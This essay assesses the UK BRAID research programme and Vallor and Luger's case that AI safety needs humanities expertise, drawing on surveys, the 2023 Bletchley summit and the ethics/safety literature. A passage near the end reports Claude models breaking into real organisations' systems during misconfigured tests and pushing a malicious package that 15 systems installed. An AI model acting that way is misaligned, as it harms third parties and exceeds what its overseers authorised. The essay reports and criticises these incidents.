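The most specific claim of influence is that BRAID-funded research "has influenced the creation" of the AI strategy of Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster. The claim comes from Macapagal (2026), *BRAID research project shapes new AI strategy*, a news item from the Edinburgh institute that hosts BRAID. But Suspilne's *AI Strategy* (2026), which its board approved in August, mentions neither BRAID nor Edinburgh. Its acknowledgements list people from the BBC, the European Broadcasting Union and several other European broadcasters, and the European Union partly funded the document.

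The research may still have influenced Suspilne's strategy. Wright's study is the most likely influence, since Suspilne intends to favour tools it builds and hosts itself, partly to keep control of its data. But a broadcaster in a country at war has its own reasons to protect its data. Suspilne also plans to have an "AI Multiplier" in every department to help colleagues, much like the newsroom contact that Luger and her BBC co-authors recommended. That resemblance is weak evidence, because other people could easily have had the same idea. Sophia Krauel, who led the writing of the strategy, could provide better evidence by describing what she read and what she changed because of it.

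UKRI's page on BRAID lists the numbers of awards, partners and artworks but cites no independent evaluation of their effects. The AHRC's original goals would be hard to evaluate anyway. If British trust in AI rose by five percentage points next year, nobody could say how much of the rise was due to BRAID, a £15.9 million research programme. Individual projects are easier to test. For instance, the live music demonstrator aims to give musicians new ways to get credit and payment for their performances, so its team could compare what musicians earn with and without the new tools.

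Even art can have effects that outsiders can check. *ImageNet Roulette*, part of a 2019 exhibition by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, let people upload a photograph of themselves and see the often offensive labels that a widely used image database would give them. Five days after the exhibition opened, the database's managers announced that they would remove 600,000 pictures, according to Tollon and Vallor. Anyone can check what the managers removed and when, although the timing doesn't prove that the exhibition caused the decision. UKRI says that each work in *Tipping Point* "gave audiences a new way of thinking about AI", which someone could check only by asking the audiences.

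## Why do Luger and Vallor say AI safety needs more than technical experts?

Luger and Vallor explained the reasoning behind BRAID in two essays in 2023. The first, for UKRI, launched the programme. IHBC, a professional body for building conservation, reproduced it in a post titled *How the arts and humanities are crucial to responsible AI*. The second criticised the British government's plans for AI safety. Luger's views on safety are hard to separate from Vallor's because she seems to have published nothing on public trust or AI safety under her name alone since then, and her Edinburgh College of Art profile describes a focus on policy, design, exclusion and consent. Vallor developed the argument further with Tollon in BRAID's landscape study.

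### Power that people can question

The UKRI essay starts from the idea that AI is a new source of social power, like writing or the steam engine. Vallor and Luger call AI's intelligence "borrowed" because the software extracts patterns from data that intelligent people made, and they don't think it has a mind. But whoever controls AI can do a lot to other people, and in a democracy that power needs legitimacy. The people subject to it must have a say in how others use it and be able to hold them to account.

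Vallor and Luger call the challenge of AI "a moral and political one" rather than a technical or scientific one, because technical improvements can't resolve every fair complaint about it. Suppose a council uses software to choose which benefit claimants to investigate, and the software is right nine times out of ten. A claimant it picks has a fair complaint if nobody at the council can explain why or hear an appeal, and raising the accuracy to 95% would not resolve that complaint.

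They then blame modern education for leaving societies badly prepared for it. Schools and universities separate technical skill from moral, political and creative judgement, which they treat as "soft". Hans Jonas, a philosopher who wrote about technology and responsibility, gave Vallor and Luger the idea of a dangerous gap between a society's power and its wisdom. In the council's case, the programmers may never have studied what makes a decision fair, and the people who have can't follow the code.

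The claim that divided education causes irresponsible AI is the weakest step in the argument, because Vallor and Luger give no evidence for it. Tollon and Vallor later described the pressure to rush products out, and a programmer with a philosophy degree still faces that pressure.

### Would accountability raise public trust?

Vallor and Luger call the lack of accountability to the people AI affects most "a key obstacle to earning public trust in AI". If trust has to be earned, distrust may be a reasonable response to how companies and governments behave, and better publicity won't remove it. Tollon and Vallor add that transparency does not automatically produce trust in a technology, and that giving everyone access to AI does not make it democratic. The public has to grant AI its legitimacy, and for that people need real influence over how companies develop it and how governments regulate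 it.

Luger and Vallor warn that distrust could harm AI as it has harmed vaccines and climate policy, where it has reduced uptake and delayed investment. The comparison doesn't fit their argument well. People who reject vaccines are mostly wrong about them, so accurate information is a large part of the remedy, whereas the claimant who distrusts the council's software may be right.

The British government's science and technology department (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 80% thought legislation was needed to make AI safer, and 78% wanted it to make AI development more transparent. Only 35% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in big technology companies to keep personal data safe, compared with 73% for the NHS.

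The Ada Lovelace Institute's poll of 1,928 adults in late 2025 is more relevant to Vallor and Luger's point. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reports that 84% worried about the government putting the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. The groups who most expected AI to harm them, including older people and those without higher education, also felt least able to influence how it is governed. The institute is BRAID's partner and argues for stricter regulation, but the government's much larger survey had broadly similar results.

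Neither survey shows that accountability would raise trust. The best evidence is in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), where 72% of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. But they were predicting their own feelings, so a better test would measure the same people's trust before and after a new right of appeal came into force.

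Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to remove distrust either. In *AI: the growing UK pushback*, Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues report that attitudes have become more negative over three years, based on a June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults. Generation Z adults were more likely to use AI regularly and were overwhelmingly confident in their ability to do so, yet they saw more risks than benefits and were more likely to limit their use. King's College London reports that 29% of people in the same survey felt positive about AI, compared with 63% about the NHS.

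These results weaken one of Tollon and Vallor's reasons for caring about trust, that people won't widely adopt AI without it. DSIT found that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months, so many people use it despite their doubts. The argument about legitimacy still holds, and may be stronger. Most people in the survey by Devlin and colleagues thought avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible, and people have a better claim to control a power they can't escape. Devlin and colleagues also ask how anyone can meaningfully consent in that position, which is the problem Luger raised about sensors in 2013.

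### Crash-test dummies and pulse oximeters

On 4 September 2023, the British government announced that it would hold an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. The summit would focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In a progress report three days later, the government's Frontier AI Taskforce called technical evaluations "critical" and said it was hiring technical AI experts "at start-up speed". Its new advisory board drew its members from AI research and national security.

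Vallor and Luger replied that month in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. They called AI safety "a vital and urgent priority" and agreed that the government needed a great deal of technical expertise. But they argued against relying on it alone, drawing on the history of other dangerous technologies.

Their main example is the car. Engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body and wrongly assumed these would protect women equally well. Vallor and Luger say women died at much higher rates as a result. Engineers can get precise, repeatable results from a dummy of the wrong size and still learn little about what would happen to a smaller driver.

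The pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, failed in a similar way. Its designers did not make sure it was accurate on darker skin, and during the COVID pandemic it routinely missed dangerously low oxygen levels in patients from some of the worst-affected groups. Vallor and Luger also mention laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, where tired and distracted people make mistakes, and computer security, where attackers often find it easier to fool a person than to break the software.

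The examples show that a competent technical team can overlook the people its product will harm, but they are weaker support for bringing in the arts and humanities. The car designers needed to know about women's bodies, and the oximeter's designers needed to test it on more patients. Specialists in anatomy, medicine and psychology could have met most of those needs. The best reply is that choosing which body counts as normal is also a question of justice, which historians and philosophers are used to asking, though a good medical statistician might ask it too.

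Tollon and Vallor argue that technical experts often judge a tool by how it works for an imaginary average user, and they list failures in facial recognition, predictive policing, fraud detection and hiring. They also say these experts give more weight to harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and injuries, than to humiliation or injustice. Waiting until there are enough incidents to count can delay the discovery of a problem that the people affected have already described.

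Their other complaint is that many technologists see the path of AI as inevitable and so overlook regulation and other ways to change it. This criticism is less convincing when applied to people who work on safety. In a highly technical report published in September 2026, Anthropic supported a coordinated slowing of frontier development so that safety research could keep up.

### Who built the safety tools?

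Vallor and Luger claim that computer scientists developed "the most effective AI safety tools we have" together with social scientists, philosophers, designers and civil society groups. Their two examples are red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and algorithmic auditing, which checks whether a system produces unjust, dangerous or false outputs.

The claim is too broad. Luger and Vallor name no particular team, and they say that red-teaming came from cybersecurity, which is largely a technical field. Technical researchers also did much of the work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Methods for finding concepts inside a neural network, or for monitoring a model's written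 reasoning, came mainly from the safety papers. Participatory methods, which involve the people a system affects, were almost completely absent from them.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analysed titles and abstracts, which don't show who was on each team. Still, so little safety research mentions participatory work that it would be hard to argue the research depended on it.

A better defence of Vallor and Luger's view is that even using a technical method can involve a choice about values. For example, developers often train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. If someone asks whether to give up a job to look after an elderly parent, raters in Leeds and Lagos may prefer different answers. The training method can teach the chatbot either preference, but someone has to choose the raters and tell them what a good answer is.

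Vallor and Luger raised the same issue about the summit's aims. The government worried that advanced systems might stop following "our values and intentions", and they asked whose values and intentions it meant. The government also left out systems it considered "low risk", and they asked who faced that low risk. The council's software would pose little risk to a minister, but a claimant could lose a month's income because of it. They also asked whether people should trade justice or civil liberties for safety, and quoted Rousseau's remark that people can live peacefully in dungeons too.

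Luger and Vallor go too far when they say in their Edinburgh Futures Institute essay that safety is "a human and social concern, not a technical one". Their next sentence accepts that technical approaches are part of what is needed, a more defensible position that few people would dispute. In *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (British Academy), the UK's four national academies, including the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that AI was "not solely a technical matter". They wanted governments to address both near-term harms and existential risk.

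### What would other experts change?

Experts from other fields might look for failures that overall test results hide. Suppose a hospital tests a chatbot that decides how urgently patients need a doctor, and it gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, or 95%. It is right for 873 of the 900 patients who speak English as a first language (97%), but for only 77 of the 100 who don't. A researcher who knows how language affects medical care would ask for the separate figures before the hospital bought the system. By interviewing patients, the researcher might also find some who gave up because the chatbot kept misunderstanding their pain, and so never appeared in the results.

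Other experts can therefore change what a team measures and what it counts as evidence. But once somebody has asked for the separate figures, the calculation is simple, and a technical team could make it a routine check.

The humanities have a stronger claim when measurement can't settle a decision. If the developer could prevent 10 errors in the smaller group only by causing 15 more in the larger one, the total would rise from 50 errors to 55, but the gap between the groups would shrink. Further testing could not settle whether the hospital should make that change. A philosopher could explain what is at stake, but has no more right than the engineer to decide for the patients. Vallor and Luger ask "who gets to decide?" but don't describe a procedure for answering that question. One such procedure would be a panel of patients with the power to delay the purchase.

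BRAID has not yet produced a good example of such a change in frontier safety. Tollon and Vallor say that one of its fellowships, Muted Registers, extends red-teaming beyond reducing harm to the question "what other worlds are possible?" This could help someone designing a public service, but it is unlikely to help a tester find out whether a model will assist with a cyberattack. Even the influence on Ukraine's public broadcaster that Macapagal describes would be weak evidence about the most capable models.

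### Were the frontier risks speculative?

The most dated part of the Edinburgh Futures Institute essay is its description of frontier models as a "speculative long-term horizon". Vallor and Luger were right that many people "aren't safe from AI now", and they feared that distant dangers would take attention away from present ones. Tollon and Vallor were still calling the risks at the centre of AI safety "speculative" in June 2025.

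In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers reran parts of that incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's testing before release had not shown that the models could misbehave this seriously.

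Vallor and Luger could fairly reply that people also made mistakes. All four tests came from the same outside partner, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The instructions did not say which systems the models could attack. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. The case is much like the laboratory in the 2023 essay, where safety depends on what tired and distracted people do. Someone who studied how staff set up and check such tests might have prevented the break-ins without knowing anything about neural networks.

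But "speculative" is still the wrong word. Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, and argued that a model should behave well even when other safeguards fail. Its researchers needed technical methods, including analysis of the models' internal activity, to investigate why these models hadn't behaved well. The incidents show frontier models causing harm that nobody authorised, which is a present danger and a warning about later ones. They are not evidence that a superintelligence will escape human control, because the models kept to their assigned task and did not try to hide what they had done.

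The essay's prediction about a narrowing path has held up better, though politicians did most of the narrowing, rather than the technical experts Vallor and Luger worried about. The government set up an AI Safety Institute after the summit, and its early work included AI's effects on society. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa writes in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the institute also removed references to "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" from its public material, and attributes the shift to Britain's alignment with new American priorities.

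### BRAID between ethics and safety

Vallor and Luger's UKRI essay lists AI safety among the new interdisciplinary fields that were working out what responsible AI might mean. Tollon and Vallor likewise group AI ethics and AI safety together, since both try to reduce AI's harms and secure its benefits. They acknowledge deep divisions over which risks to put first and how to deal with them, but suggest that governments' retreat from safety in 2025 gave both sides a new reason to cooperate.

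Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the two fields deal with these tensions. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, they avoid the disagreement, often in the name of neutrality. In compartmentalised coexistence, they share conferences and committees but pursue separate work. In critical bridging, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour, the two sides state their disagreements openly and work together on problems both recognise.

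They found several such problems in the 3,550 papers, including poor benchmarks, weak governance and systems that nobody can adequately explain. The language of safety papers was also growing closer to that of ethics papers, although they caution that AI writing tools may have made scientific prose more uniform. One of the researchers classified all the papers. The study leaves out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer approach that tries to bring social science into safety research. The omission matters here because that approach is the closest to what Vallor and Luger want.

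Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not discuss BRAID, but its publications and projects suggest that it aims at critical bridging and in practice is closer to compartmentalised coexistence. The September 2023 essay is confrontational in tone, but it criticises government policy and doesn't try to discredit safety researchers. Despite the programme's partnerships, however, none of the BRAID projects that Tollon and Vallor use to illustrate their lessons has humanities researchers working with safety researchers on loss of control. A fellowship inside the AI Security Institute to study how people design and supervise tests of frontier models would be a practical way to start such collaboration.
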